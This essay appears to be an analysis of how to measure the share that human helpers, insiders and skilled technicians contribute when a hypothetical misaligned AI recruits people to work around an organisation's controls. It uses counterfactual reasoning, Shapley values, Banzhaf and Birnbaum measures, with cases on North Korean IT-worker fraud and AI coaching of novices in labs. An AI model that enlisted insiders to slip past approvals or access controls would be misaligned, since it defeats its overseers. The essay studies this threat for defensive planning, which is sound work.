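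Robots can also work only where someone has put them. A humanoid on a car production line lets an AI do physical work on that line, but not in an office across the road. For the next few years, hiring a person will probably remain easier for a one-off errand in an arbitrary place, while robots replace human labor first at sites that have already bought them.

### A trusted person in a particular place

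North Korea has in effect tested what a capable remote actor still needs from local people. Its IT workers could do the programming jobs they applied for, but many American employers wanted staff who lived in the United States. US residents helped the workers appear to live there. US prosecutors have published figures for several of these schemes.

*Arizona Woman Sentenced for $17M Information Technology Worker Fraud Scheme* (US Justice Department, July 2025) describes the largest case, in which Christina Chapman helped North Korean workers defraud 309 American businesses and two foreign ones. The scheme ran for about three years and brought in more than $17 million for her and for North Korea. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison.

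In June 2025 the department described a separate scheme that reached more than 100 companies and brought in over $5 million. At least six people in the United States helped run it and received a total of at least $696,000, or up to 14% of the money. In November 2025 the department announced guilty pleas from three men in a Georgia case in which employers had paid about $1.28 million in salaries. One of the men, an active-duty soldier, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $3,450 and $4,500. Together they got about 5% of the salaries.

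These cases show that skill was not enough. A government with trained programmers and a strong need for money still paid local people to do what it couldn't do from abroad. The cases also show how much one local person can support, since Chapman alone gave workers access to hundreds of companies.

Chapman may have been easy to replace. FBI agents searched her home in October 2023, and by June 2025 the authorities had searched 29 known or suspected sites of the same kind in 16 states, so plenty of other people were evidently doing similar work. The small sums in the Georgia case also suggest that helpers were replaceable, because someone essential to the scheme could have asked for more than $3,450. If the workers would have found another helper for four jobs in every five, Chapman's counterfactual contribution would be about $3.4 million of the $17 million, which is still a lot of money for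 them to lose if one person had refused.

Court records probably make local helpers look more necessary than they are. Prosecutors in the United States can most easily charge people who live there, so a scheme without local helpers would leave few defendants and little public record. The comparison with an AI is also imperfect, because North Korean workers had to look like American residents or employers would have turned them away, while an AI that a company has deliberately deployed doesn't have that problem.

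These helpers supplied presence in a country, which tens of millions of households could have provided. Far fewer people can be present in a particular building. Suppose that 12 technicians may enter a certain machine room and that one in a hundred would help. The replacement probability r is then only 0.10, and with a gap of 0.30 between p1 and p0, a willing technician contributes 27 percentage points. If instead any of 10,000 people in the city could do the job, r is practically 1 and the contribution is practically zero.

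The group of technicians is so small because its members need the employer's trust. Guards and colleagues let a technician pass because they recognize them, and they wouldn't recognize a stranger hired through a website for $25. An outsider could sometimes get in by applying for the job, but that would take months and might fail.

The AI also has to be able to rely on the person. This was easier in North Korea's schemes, because steady wages gave both sides a reason to continue. A person who helps only once, in a place where a single phone call could end the attempt, can ruin the plan by having second thoughts. For such a job, the AI needs someone whom both it and the organisation trust, and there may be no such person.

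### A skill learned by practice

If an AI can coach a beginner through a difficult manual task, a skilled person becomes as easy to replace as an unskilled one. Biology laboratories provide the best test of this, because AI models already do very well on written questions about laboratory work and researchers have measured whether that knowledge carries over to hands-on work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025 (77 people) or only the internet (76 people). Everyone worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four people (5.2%) in the group with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five (6.6%) in the group without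 it. The difference could easily be due to chance.

Experts and practised forecasters had expected higher completion rates in both groups, predicting that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would finish. They overestimated both the AI and how quickly beginners learn, and the second error is evidence that the skill is scarce.

The trial can't rule out a moderate benefit, because so few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, reports that the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimate that AI help makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants in both groups rated YouTube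 as more helpful than any single AI model, which makes sense if they needed to watch someone do the work.

A smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory found a bigger difference. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) gave ten employees with no laboratory experience a three-day task. Three of the five who had an AI model as well as the internet finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. This is weak evidence because the groups were so small. If the AI had made no difference and the same four people would have finished anyway, a random split would have put at least three of them in the AI group about a quarter of the time. Staff also gave hints to participants who got stuck.

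The UK's AI Security Institute, however, has found in internal studies that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI help, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*. It also found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for one difficult procedure with AI as with the internet alone. The first finding is compatible with the larger trial, in which a few novices succeeded without AI. The result for written plans concerns knowledge more than skill. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) draws a similar contrast between two trials published in February 2026. AI made novices about four times as accurate on computer-based questions but gave them little advantage in laboratory work.

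Professional researchers seem to have noticed the same gap. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but that it helps them less in the laboratory.

How long this gap will last depends on why it exists. If the obstacle is skill that people learn only through hands-on practice, better models may not help much until they can watch and correct a person at work. If the AI was giving bad advice, the obstacle will shrink with each new model. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026) analyzed the participants' conversations with AI from the trial of 153 people and found that the models often gave wrong advice. Models from 2026 gave more accurate answers. At least part of the failure therefore came from the models' lack of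 knowledge, and the trial's result is already somewhat out of date.

People can get better at using AI, just as models can improve. According to METR (2026), a post by one of the trial's authors, 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image for it to look at. Such trials measure a model's ability together with a beginner's skill at using it, so they may understate the help a more practised user would get. According to the post, it also isn't yet clear whether such trials understate or overstate real effects. The laboratory was fully equipped and the tasks were separate, which made the work easier than it would be outside a trial.

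Neither trial included people who were already trained. An AI that wanted a particular skill might look for people close to having it rather than beginners. Retired practitioners or workers in a neighbouring trade, for example, can tell good advice from bad and already know how to handle the tools. METR expects trials with experts to be substantially harder to run, so for some time estimates will have to guess how much AI helps such people. A sensible guess is that AI help adds more skilled people from this group than the novice trials suggest.

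Even the longer trial lasted only eight weeks, and some skills take years to learn. Nobody has run a comparable experiment on whether AI can turn a beginner into a toolmaker or a power-station operator, and the laboratory results are only loose evidence about those trades.

### Which of them is scarce

The invented figures below put the three assets through the same formula, with a gap of 0.30.

| Asset | Holders | Share willing | s | One person's contribution |
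|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, for an errand that looks harmless | 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 10% | Practically 0 |
| Trusted presence in one machine room | 12 | 1 in 100 | 5% | 25.5 points |
| The same room, after the site installs capable robots | 12 | 1 in 100 | 50% | 13.4 points |
| Practised skill | 50 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 16.5 points |
| The same skill, after AI coaching qualifies 150 more people | 200 | 1 in 100 | 10% | 3.7 points |

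Many people can already do physical tasks for an AI, and robots will add to the supply. Someone who runs an errand and says "someone else would do it" is nearly always right that the errand would get done anyway. The exception is a job that any passer-by would recognise as harmful. A smaller share of people would be willing to do it, so the number of people nearby who could do it starts to matter.

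Practised skill is still scarce, though probably less so than the 2025 trials implied. Of the human assets here, it is the most likely to lose its value through better AI advice alone, without anyone building a robot or persuading an employer. The evidence that it has become less scarce is still indirect, because more accurate AI answers in 2026 don't show that more novices finish the work. Anyone estimating how much a skilled person matters today should use a range and expect its upper end to fall.

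Trusted presence in a particular place is the scarcest of the three and the slowest to change. AI advice doesn't make a guard recognise a stranger, and a robot helps only once the people who run the site let it in. They may well do so to save money. A company that lets AI-controlled robots service its machine rooms gives the AI a trusted presence, just as a company that lets an AI approve releases, also to save money, gives it authority.

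If a job needs skill as well as trusted presence, coaching can also make the person who does it easier to replace. Suppose that only three of the 12 technicians know how to do a certain repair and that one technician in ten would help the AI. Each of the three then has a replacement probability, r, of 0.19 and contributes 24 points. If an AI could talk any of the 12 through the repair, r would rise to 0.69 and the contribution would fall to 9 points, even though the machine room would be as hard to enter as before.

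## Computing each participant's share

Participants' separate counterfactual contributions need not add up to their joint effect. Each of the three skilled technicians contributes 24 points, for a total of 72, but filling the role raises the AI's chance of success by only 30 points. The contributions of holders A and B add up to zero because either of them would have been enough.

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way to split a joint result into shares that add up to the total. He had in mind people dividing the proceeds of their cooperation, but the same arithmetic works for dividing a probability.

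### From an inventory to a game

A cooperative game consists of a list of participants and a value for every coalition, or subset of the list. Here the participants are the AI and the people it might use. The value v(S) is the chance that the AI succeeds if the members of coalition S help and everyone else on the list quietly refuses. Any coalition without the AI has a value of zero because there is no attempt to help with.

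To value a coalition, one checks the inventory for the assets its members have between them and judges the AI's chance of success with those assets. If the AI needs an engineer to prepare a change and a manager to approve it, a coalition of all three has everything it needs. Without the manager, the coalition's value is the AI's chance of succeeding without approval.

People who are not on the list can still act as substitutes, so the values must include the chance that they step in. In the first worked example, if the list contains only the AI and the original person, the AI alone has a value of 0.44, which already allows for a replacement, and the pair has a value of 0.5. Also listing the possible replacements by name would count them twice.

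One can also leave the AI off the list of participants and treat it as a fixed part of the situation. *Shapley Revisited* (Bienvenu, Figueira and Lafourcade, 2025) does this with databases. To find which records are responsible for the answer to a query, it divides responsibility among some records and treats the rest as always present. If the AI is always present, people divide only what they add to the AI's own chance of success. The games below include the AI as a participant, which lowers people's shares because the AI gets part of the credit for everything it and they do together.

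### The Shapley formula

A participant's marginal contribution to a coalition is the coalition's value with that participant minus its value without them, or v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This depends on who is already in the coalition. For example, a manager's approval is worth a lot to a coalition that has a change ready, but nothing to one that doesn't.

The Shapley value deals with this by averaging. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes the participants as lining up in a random order, with all orders equally likely. Each one's value is the average amount that he or she adds to the people already in line. For N participants, that is

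**φᵢ = (1 / N!) × the sum, over all orders, of [v(Pᵢ ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ)]**

where Pᵢ is the set of participants who come before i, and N! (N factorial, or 1 × 2 × … × N) is the number of possible orders.

Many orders put the same people ahead of i and so give the same marginal contribution. Grouping them produces a second version of the formula, with one term for each coalition S that leaves i out:

**φᵢ = the sum, over all such S, of [|S|! × (N − |S| − 1)! / N!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]**

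The |S| members of S can arrive in |S|! orders, and the people who come after i can arrive in (N − |S| − 1)! orders. Each weight is the probability of picking S by first choosing a coalition size from 0 to N − 1, with each size equally likely, and then choosing a coalition of that size at random.

Shapley arrived at the formula by writing down conditions that a fair division should meet and proving that only one division meets them all. In a common modern version there are four of these axioms:

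- Efficiency: the shares add up to the value of the full coalition.
- Symmetry: if two participants add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them, they get equal shares.
- Null participant: someone who never adds anything gets nothing.
- Linearity: if one game is the sum of two others, each participant's share in it is the sum of that participant's shares in the two.

Shapley's original paper had three axioms because he combined efficiency and the null participant axiom into one. His symmetry condition was also slightly stronger than the one above, but Bienvenu and colleagues proved that the weaker condition is enough.

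The four axioms may not all suit every use. Linearity involves adding games together, which makes no sense if the outcome is simply true or false, because two true outcomes don't add up to a larger one. Averaging games by their probability avoids this problem. If there is a 70% chance that one game describes the AI's needs and a 30% chance that another does, the weighted average of the two is itself a game, and each person's share in it is the same weighted average of their shares in the two games. Linearity is therefore a practical way to handle doubt about what the AI needs.

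### One AI and one insider

Suppose the AI has a 0.2 chance of success alone and a 0.6 chance with one insider. The insider's counterfactual contribution is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4. Computing the Shapley value requires considering both orders in which the AI and the insider could join.

| Order | What the AI adds | What the insider adds |
|---|---|---|
| AI, then insider | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Insider, then AI | 0.6 | 0 |
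| Average | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The insider's Shapley value is 0.2, half the insider's counterfactual contribution of 0.4, and the AI's Shapley value is 0.4. These Shapley values sum to the full 0.6. The AI's counterfactual contribution is 0.6, because nothing happens without the AI, so the counterfactual contributions sum to 1.0.

The halving occurs in every game with one AI and one person who can do nothing alone. In the first worked example, the person's help was worth six points, so the person's Shapley value is three. The AI would lose all six points if the person refused, and the Shapley value splits those six equally between the AI and the person.

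### Helpers who can replace one another

Now suppose the AI cannot succeed alone but is certain to succeed with any one of n equally useful helpers, all of them willing. There are n + 1 participants. In a random order, the AI completes a successful coalition whenever at least one helper has arrived before it, which means in every position except first. Its share is therefore

**n/(n + 1)**

The helpers divide the remaining 1/(n + 1) equally, so each gets

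**1/(n(n + 1))**

A direct count gives the same answer. A helper makes the difference only if the AI arrives first and that helper arrives second. The AI arrives first with probability 1/(n + 1), and the helper then arrives second with probability 1/n.

With one helper, the AI and the helper each get a share of 0.5. With ten helpers, the AI gets 0.909 and each helper gets 0.0091. Each helper's counterfactual contribution is 1 when there is only one helper and zero when there are two or more, because another helper can do the job.

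In his 1967 paper, Shapley presented the same game as a market for gloves. A pair of gloves sells for a dollar and a single glove is worthless. If one trader has a left glove and five have a right glove each, the owner of the left glove gets 83.3 cents and the others get 3.3 cents each. In a perfectly competitive market, right gloves would sell for nothing because there are too many of them. Shapley thought the owners of right gloves deserved some credit because they could band together and hold back their gloves. The AI's helpers could likewise band together and withhold their help.

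The AI's share also rises from 0.5 to 0.909 as the number of helpers goes from one to ten, although the AI has not become more capable. Bienvenu and colleagues make a related complaint about databases, where adding one relevant record changes the scores of all the others because the scores must add up to a fixed total. A Shapley value is one participant's share of a total divided among a given list of participants. It is a poor measure of ability, and comparing one person's value across lists of different lengths can mislead.

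If the AI needs k of the n helpers, it makes the difference when at least k of them have arrived before it. That is true in n + 1 − k of the n + 1 positions, so the AI's share is (n + 1 − k)/(n + 1). The helpers divide the other k/(n + 1), and each gets

**k/(n(n + 1))**

These are the shares for the 20 administrators in the earlier inventory if all of them are willing and the AI has everything else it needs.

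| Administrators the AI needs | AI's share | Each administrator's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.952 | 0.0024 |
| 2 | 0.905 | 0.0048 |
| 10 | 0.524 | 0.024 |
| 20 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

When the AI needs all 20 administrators, everyone is indispensable, so all 21 participants get the same share. Moving from a one-person to a two-person rule exactly doubles each administrator's share. Unlike the rule's effect on an administrator's counterfactual contribution, this doubling doesn't depend on how common willing colleagues are, because the Shapley formula doesn't include willingness.

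In practice, help often raises the AI's chance of success gradually. Shapley solved the general case using a landlord and a group of peasants, where the harvest depends on how many peasants work. The landlord gets the average harvest across every possible number of peasants, from zero to all of them, and the peasants split the rest equally. If the AI is the landlord and each of ten helpers adds 0.1 to its chance of success, the AI gets 0.5 and each helper gets 0.05. Each helper's Shapley value is again half of their counterfactual contribution.

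### One insider whom nobody can replace

In the last game, the AI needs a particular insider and also any one of n helpers. There are n + 2 participants. A helper makes the difference only by arriving third, after the AI and the insider and before any other helper. The AI and the insider can take the first two places in either order, so the probability of this is

**2/(n(n + 1)(n + 2))**

All n helpers together get n times that, or 2/((n + 1)(n + 2)). The AI and the insider are equally indispensable, so they split the rest evenly and each gets

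**1/2 − 1/((n + 1)(n + 2))**

With ten helpers, the AI and the insider each get about 0.492 and each helper gets about 0.0015, so the insider's share is 325 times a helper's. The insider and the helpers don't differ in ability, effort or risk in this game, so the difference in shares comes entirely from position. The AI can choose any of ten people for the helper's role but has only one candidate for the insider's.

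With n helpers, the ratio of the insider's share to one helper's share is n²(n + 3)/4, which grows roughly with the cube of n. It is 1 with one helper, 5 with two, 325 with ten and 2,300 with twenty. Nearly all of that growth comes from the helpers' shrinking shares, because the insider's share rises only from 0.333 with one helper to 0.492 with ten and can never exceed one half. Anyone who reports a large ratio should therefore report the shares too, since the ratio may mostly reflect the number of spare helpers.

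The ratio also depends on how confident we are that the AI needs the insider. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the AI could succeed with any one of the ten helpers and no insider. By linearity, the insider's share is then 0.3 × 0.492 = 0.148, and each helper's is 0.7 × 0.0091 + 0.3 × 0.0015 = 0.0068. The ratio falls from 325 to 22.

### The Banzhaf index and Birnbaum's measure

The Banzhaf index, which dates from 1965, uses the same marginal contributions as the Shapley value but gives every coalition equal weight:

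**βᵢ = (1 / 2^(N − 1)) × the sum, over all S without i, of [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]**

The Banzhaf index is the average amount that a participant adds if each of the others tosses a fair coin to decide whether to take part. The Shapley value gives more weight to very small and very large coalitions. In the game with the insider and ten helpers, a helper adds something to only one of the 2,048 coalitions of other participants, the one that contains just the AI and the insider. The helper's whole score therefore depends on that coalition's weight, which is 1/660 in the Shapley formula and 1/2,048 in the Banzhaf index. Banzhaf scores don't generally add up to the value of the full coalition, although some analysts rescale them so that they do.

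Engineers reached the same calculations by studying machines. A machine's reliability is the probability that it works, given how likely each of its parts is to work. In the late 1960s, Birnbaum defined a part's importance as the machine's reliability when the part is certain to work minus its reliability when the part is certain to fail.

Szajowski and Średnicka (2021), in *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components*, give an example of a machine with three parts that work with probabilities 0.95, 0.99 and 0.96. If the machine needs all three, their importances are 0.950, 0.912 and 0.941, so the least reliable part matters most. If any one part is enough, the importances are 0.0004, 0.002 and 0.0005. The most reliable part then matters most, because the other two are the pair most likely to fail together.

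Birnbaum's measure applies to people if "works" is read as "helps". When n holders are each willing with probability w and one is enough, the measure for a holder is (1 − w)^(n − 1), the chance that none of the others is willing. This is the 1 − r of earlier sections, so the formula (1 − r)(p1 − p0) is Birnbaum's measure multiplied by the gap, p1 − p0. The formula for a two-person rule applies the same measure to a machine that needs k working parts.

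### Owen's link between the three

The mathematician Guillermo Owen found a single function that produces all three measures. Owen (1972), in *Multilinear Extensions of Games*, extended a game from definite coalitions to probabilities. If participant i takes part with probability xᵢ, independently of the others, the expected value of the resulting coalition is

**f(x₁, …, x_N) = the sum, over all S, of v(S) × (xᵢ for each member of S) × (1 − xⱼ for each non-member)**

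with everything in each term multiplied together. This is the multilinear extension of the game. For a machine that either works or fails, it is identical to the reliability function, as Marichal and Mathonet (2012), in *Computing system signatures through reliability functions*, explain.

The slope of f with respect to xᵢ is the difference that participant i makes on average, given how likely everyone else is to take part. The three measures evaluate this slope at different probabilities:

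- Birnbaum's measure uses the best estimate of each participant's own probability.
- The Banzhaf index sets every probability to one half, as Owen (1975), in *Multilinear extensions and the banzhaf value*, showed.
- The Shapley value gives everyone the same probability p and averages the slope over all values of p from 0 to 1.

In the game with one insider and n helpers, f is the product of the AI's probability of taking part, the insider's probability, and the probability that at least one helper takes part. The slope of f with respect to the insider's probability is the product of the other two factors, which is p(1 − (1 − p)^n) when everyone else takes part with probability p. Setting p to one half gives the Banzhaf index, 1/2 − 1/2^(n + 1). Integrating over p from 0 to 1 gives 1/2 − 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)), which is the Shapley value found above by counting orders.

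The results for ten helpers show how much depends on the probabilities.

| Measure | Who is likely to take part | Insider | Each helper | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley | Everyone equally, averaged over all probabilities | 0.492 | 0.0015 | 325 |
| Banzhaf | Everyone, with probability 1/2 | 0.4995 | 0.0005 | 1,023 |
| Birnbaum | The AI for certain, the insider 1 in 100, each helper 1 in 10 | 0.651 | 0.0039 | 168 |
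| Birnbaum, once the insider has agreed | The AI and the insider for certain, each helper 1 in 10 | 0.651 | 0.387 | 1.7 |

The insider matters a great deal in every row, but a helper's figure varies by a factor of almost 800. When the insider is unlikely to agree, a helper's choice hardly matters because the attempt will probably fail anyway. Once the insider has agreed, there is a 39% chance that none of the other nine helpers is willing and the attempt depends on this one. The Shapley value averages over situations like these without showing which one a particular helper is in, and this is part of the dispute over which measure should guide decisions.

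Owen's function also shows why the first game halved the insider's contribution. The Shapley value varies the AI's probability of taking part from 0 to 1, along with everyone else's, so on average the AI is present only half the time. That seems odd when the AI is the one making the offer. Treating the AI as a fixed part of the situation, rather than listing it as a participant, gives the insider the full 0.4.

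In *Importance of system components and fault tree events*, Barlow and Proschan (1975) proposed measuring a part's importance by the probability that its failure is the one that stops the machine. They offered this as an improvement on Birnbaum's measure. If the parts' lifetimes are independent and follow the same distribution, this probability equals the Shapley value, which gives another way to interpret a participant's share. If the participants leave the attempt one at a time in random order, a person's share is the chance that their departure ends it. A helper's departure ends it only if the other nine helpers have already left and the AI and the insider are still there.

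The method also works when a person's importance is hard to see from an organisation chart. Marichal and Mathonet analyse a machine with two separate routes to success, each needing two parts, and a fifth part that links the routes so that half of one can work with half of the other. Each of the four main parts gets a share of 7/30 (0.233), and the link gets 1/15 (0.067). Similarly, a go-between who knows everyone can seem central to a group while contributing much less than the people on either side.

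If a second insider who could do the same job is added to the earlier game, integrating the new slopes gives each insider a share of 0.160 instead of 0.492, each of the ten helpers 0.0027, and the AI 0.653. The first insider loses two thirds of their share. The AI and the second insider split nearly all of that loss equally, even though the second insider may never do anything.

### Large groups

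The coalition formula has a term for every subset of participants, and each extra participant doubles the number of subsets. Ten participants have about a thousand subsets, 20 have about a million and 50 have about a quadrillion. Listing the orders takes far more work, since 20 participants can line up in more than two quintillion ways. *Shapley Value on Uncertain Data* (2026) describes the exact calculation as #P-hard in general, which means nobody knows a fast method that always works. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, put the practical limit at tens of participants unless the game has special structure.

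Organisations often have such structure, because many of their members are interchangeable for this purpose. The company in the earlier inventory had 20 administrators, 3 managers, 500 engineers and 50 contractors. Those 573 people and the AI form too many coalitions to list. But if the people within each role are alike, only the number from each role matters, which leaves about 2.1 million combinations that include the AI. An ordinary computer can handle that many. A clever method can also be faster than brute force in a particular game. Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, calculated the exact values for the American electoral college, a game with 51 players.

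Two years earlier, the same two researchers had estimated those values by random sampling, and this is still the simplest method for a large group whose members all differ. It goes as follows:

1. Shuffle the participants into a random order.
2. Add them one at a time and record how much each one raises the coalition's value.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average each participant's results.

*Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021) points out that a single random ordering of the participants provides one observation of each participant's contribution. Each ordering requires only one evaluation per participant, plus one for the empty coalition. The typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of orderings, so halving the error takes four times as many.

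Maleki and colleagues worked out how many orders are enough. If marginal contributions lie between 0 and 1, the number of orders that keeps one participant's error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ is

**ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)**

Estimating a share to within one percentage point 95% of the time requires sampling about 18,400 orders, however many participants there are, which a computer can do easily. An error of one point matters little for the insider, whose share is 0.492, but it is more than six times a helper's share of 0.0015. In a sample of 1,000 orders, there is a 22% chance that a given helper never makes the difference between failure and success, and so appears to contribute nothing. An analyst who knows that the ten helpers are alike can largely avoid this problem by averaging their results. Otherwise, estimating small shares requires far more orders or a method such as the one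 Maleki and colleagues recommend, which divides the possible coalitions into groups and samples each group separately.

However, sampling more orders cannot correct errors in the coalitions' values. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026), which uses the method to choose text for a language model, includes a proof that splits the error into two parts. One part shrinks as the number of orders grows. The other can be as large as twice the biggest error in any coalition's value, because a marginal contribution is the difference between two values and both can be wrong. With 12 participants and a million orders, the sampling part is below 0.004, but if the values may be wrong by 0.1, the part due to those errors can reach 0.2.

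The worst case doesn't always arise. In the game with one AI and one insider, suppose the true chance of success might be between 0.1 and 0.3 for the AI alone and between 0.5 and 0.7 with the insider. The insider's Shapley value then lies between 0.1 and 0.3, which is still a threefold range that more computation can't narrow.

For a misaligned AI, people have to judge each coalition's value, so the limit is their time rather than computing time. With 12 participants, there are 2,048 coalitions that include the AI, and a panel that spent five minutes on each would need about 170 hours. Machine-learning researchers have a similar problem when finding one coalition's value means retraining a model. *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026) fits a statistical model to the values found so far and uses it to choose the coalition whose value should reveal most about the shares. In tests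 on games with 8 to 101 players, this gave more accurate shares than existing methods when only a few evaluations were possible.

This approach treats each evaluation as almost exact, which an expert's guess is not. But a panel could still borrow the idea of focusing on the evaluations that affect the shares most. In the game with one insider and ten helpers, the shares depend almost entirely on whether the AI and a helper could succeed without the insider, so studying that question will improve the estimate far more than distinguishing among the ten helpers.

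## Choosing between counterfactual and Shapley measures

If everyone helps in the game with one insider and ten interchangeable helpers, the insider's counterfactual contribution is 1 and each helper's is zero. The insider's Shapley value is 0.492 and each helper's is 0.0015. All four figures are correct, but the two measures suit different questions.

A well-placed person deciding whether to accept an AI's offer needs to know what would change if they refused, which is their counterfactual contribution. A court or a historian dividing blame afterwards needs shares that add up to the whole outcome, as Shapley values do. A security team deciding which roles to protect doesn't know who will be willing to help the AI, so it needs a measure that covers many combinations of people.

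### The case for Shapley values

Sempere's 2019 post *Shapley values* argues that people who try to measure how much good their work does should maximise their Shapley value instead of their counterfactual impact. One of its examples is calculus, which Newton and Leibniz invented at roughly the same time. Either would have invented it without the other, so each had a counterfactual impact of zero. The Shapley value gives each of them half the credit.

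In another example, ten people each replicate GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and make it freely available. The first release does all the damage, which the post sets at ten million units. Each person has a counterfactual impact of zero, because the other nine would have caused the damage anyway. Each person's Shapley value is a million units of harm.

How serious this is for counterfactuals depends on when the ten people decide. If nine have certainly released the model already, a tenth release does no further harm. If someone then offers the tenth person half a million units of good in exchange for releasing it, a person who uses the Shapley measure counts a million units of harm and refuses, which loses the half million without preventing any harm. The Shapley measure does better if nobody has released the model yet and all ten get the same offer. If they use the counterfactual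 measure and each assume that the others will accept, all ten accept, which produces five million units of good and ten million of harm. They would all refuse if they each counted a million units of harm.

The post's best argument uses two donors, Alice and Bob, who have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a project worth 15 units, or each can fund a separate project worth 10. Each donor's counterfactual impact is 15 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so this measure favours the joint project even though the separate projects would produce 20 in total. Each donor's Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, which favours the better plan. But suppose Bob has already paid his half of the joint project and can't get it back. If Alice now funds a separate project, the total is only 10, while paying the other half would make it 15. Shapley values are therefore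 useful when Alice and Bob choose a plan together, but misleading when Alice has to take Bob's choice as given.

Sempere also describes a job with several equally good applicants, which has the same form as the game with one AI and n helpers. The post contains two errors, neither of which affects the argument. For seven applicants, it gives the organisation 85.71% of the value and each applicant 2.38%, but those are the figures for six applicants, and the correct figures for seven are 87.5% and 1.79%. Sempere also conjectures that the organisation's share with n applicants is (n − 1)/n, but it is n/(n + 1).

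### Why a share is a poor guide to a decision

In "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already rejected decisions based on shares. He calls the first mistake the share-of-the-total view, which credits each person who helps produce a benefit with an equal part of it.

He imagines a hundred trapped miners whom any four people can save by standing on a platform. Four people are ready to go, and a fifth could either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people single-handedly. If the fifth person joins, each rescuer's share is twenty lives, which is more than ten. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so joining saves no additional miners and leaves the ten to die. The fifth person's Shapley value for joining is also twenty lives, because the five rescuers are interchangeable.

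Shares can also be too small. In a second case, a mission to save a hundred people needs all four of the people available, and one of them could save fifty others by leaving. That person's share of the mission is only 25 lives, but if they left to save the fifty, the hundred would die.

Parfit shows that adjusting a person's share for their effect on other people's shares gives the counterfactual result. In the first case, the fifth rescuer reduces each of the other four shares from 25 lives to 20, and subtracting that total loss of 20 from the fifth rescuer's own share of 20 leaves zero. In the second, the fourth rescuer adds 25 lives to each of the other three shares, and adding those 75 to the fourth rescuer's own 25 gives 100.

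These cases contradict an informal proof in Sempere's post that people who each maximise their Shapley value per dollar will together do the most good. Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026), in *It Pays to Brag?*, prove a more general result about someone who can produce a piece of work in several ways. Any rule that hands out all the credit, gives none to people who never contribute anything, and gives no extra credit for overlapping contributions can reward the creator most for choosing the worst option. The Shapley value is one such rule. For example, suppose a programmer can either write a feature alone, worth 0.01, or use a colleague's code that provides the whole feature, worth 1. The programmer gets 0.01 of credit for the first and none for the second.

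Adding up counterfactual contributions is a mistake when they come to more than the whole, just as it was when A's and B's were both zero. The Substack essay *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debate in which two of three judges vote for the winner. The winner and each of those two judges are counterfactually responsible for the whole victory, so there are three full contributions to one result. Each figure compares what happened with what would have happened if one person had acted differently, so adding the figures doesn't show what would have happened if all of them had.

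### Who counts as a participant

A Shapley value also depends on how the analyst lists the participants. In the earlier game with one AI and one insider, the AI had a 0.2 chance of success alone and 0.6 with the insider. Suppose the organisation now splits the insider's role between two people and the AI needs both.

| | One insider | Two insiders, both needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI's Shapley value | 0.4 | 0.333 |
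| Each insider's Shapley value | 0.2 | 0.133 |
| All insiders together | 0.2 | 0.267 |
| Each insider's counterfactual contribution, if everyone else helps | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Splitting the role reduces each insider's share by a third but increases the role's total share. Each insider can still prevent the same loss of 0.4 by refusing. That figure falls to 0.04 if the other insider has only a one in ten chance of helping, but this change reflects a real difference in the other insider's behavior. The Shapley values would change even if the two were a married couple who always acted together and the analyst started counting them as two participants instead of one.

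Sempere acknowledges the problem. In one of the post's examples, a charity sends reminders that lead 500,000 more people to get vaccinated, using clinics the government built. If the government counts as one participant, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 people. If it counts as ten agencies, all of them necessary, the charity's value falls to about 45,000 for the same work.

A long list of contributors can make almost anyone on it look unimportant. An AI needs electricity, so an analyst could add eight power-station workers without whom it could do nothing. That would cut the insider's share from 0.2 to 0.04, even if the workers know nothing about the AI and would go to work whatever the insider did. People whose choices are not in question belong with background conditions such as roads and weather, not on the list. The same reasoning supports leaving out the AI when comparing the people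 who might help it.

### Harm that people do together

Using counterfactuals to guide decisions does not have to excuse everyone whose help was unnecessary. Parfit proposes that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm someone, even if it harms nobody by itself. The second mistake he describes is to assume that only the effects of a particular act can make it wrong. In his example, two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Neither makes the victim worse off, given what the other does, but it is absurd to conclude that neither acts wrongly.

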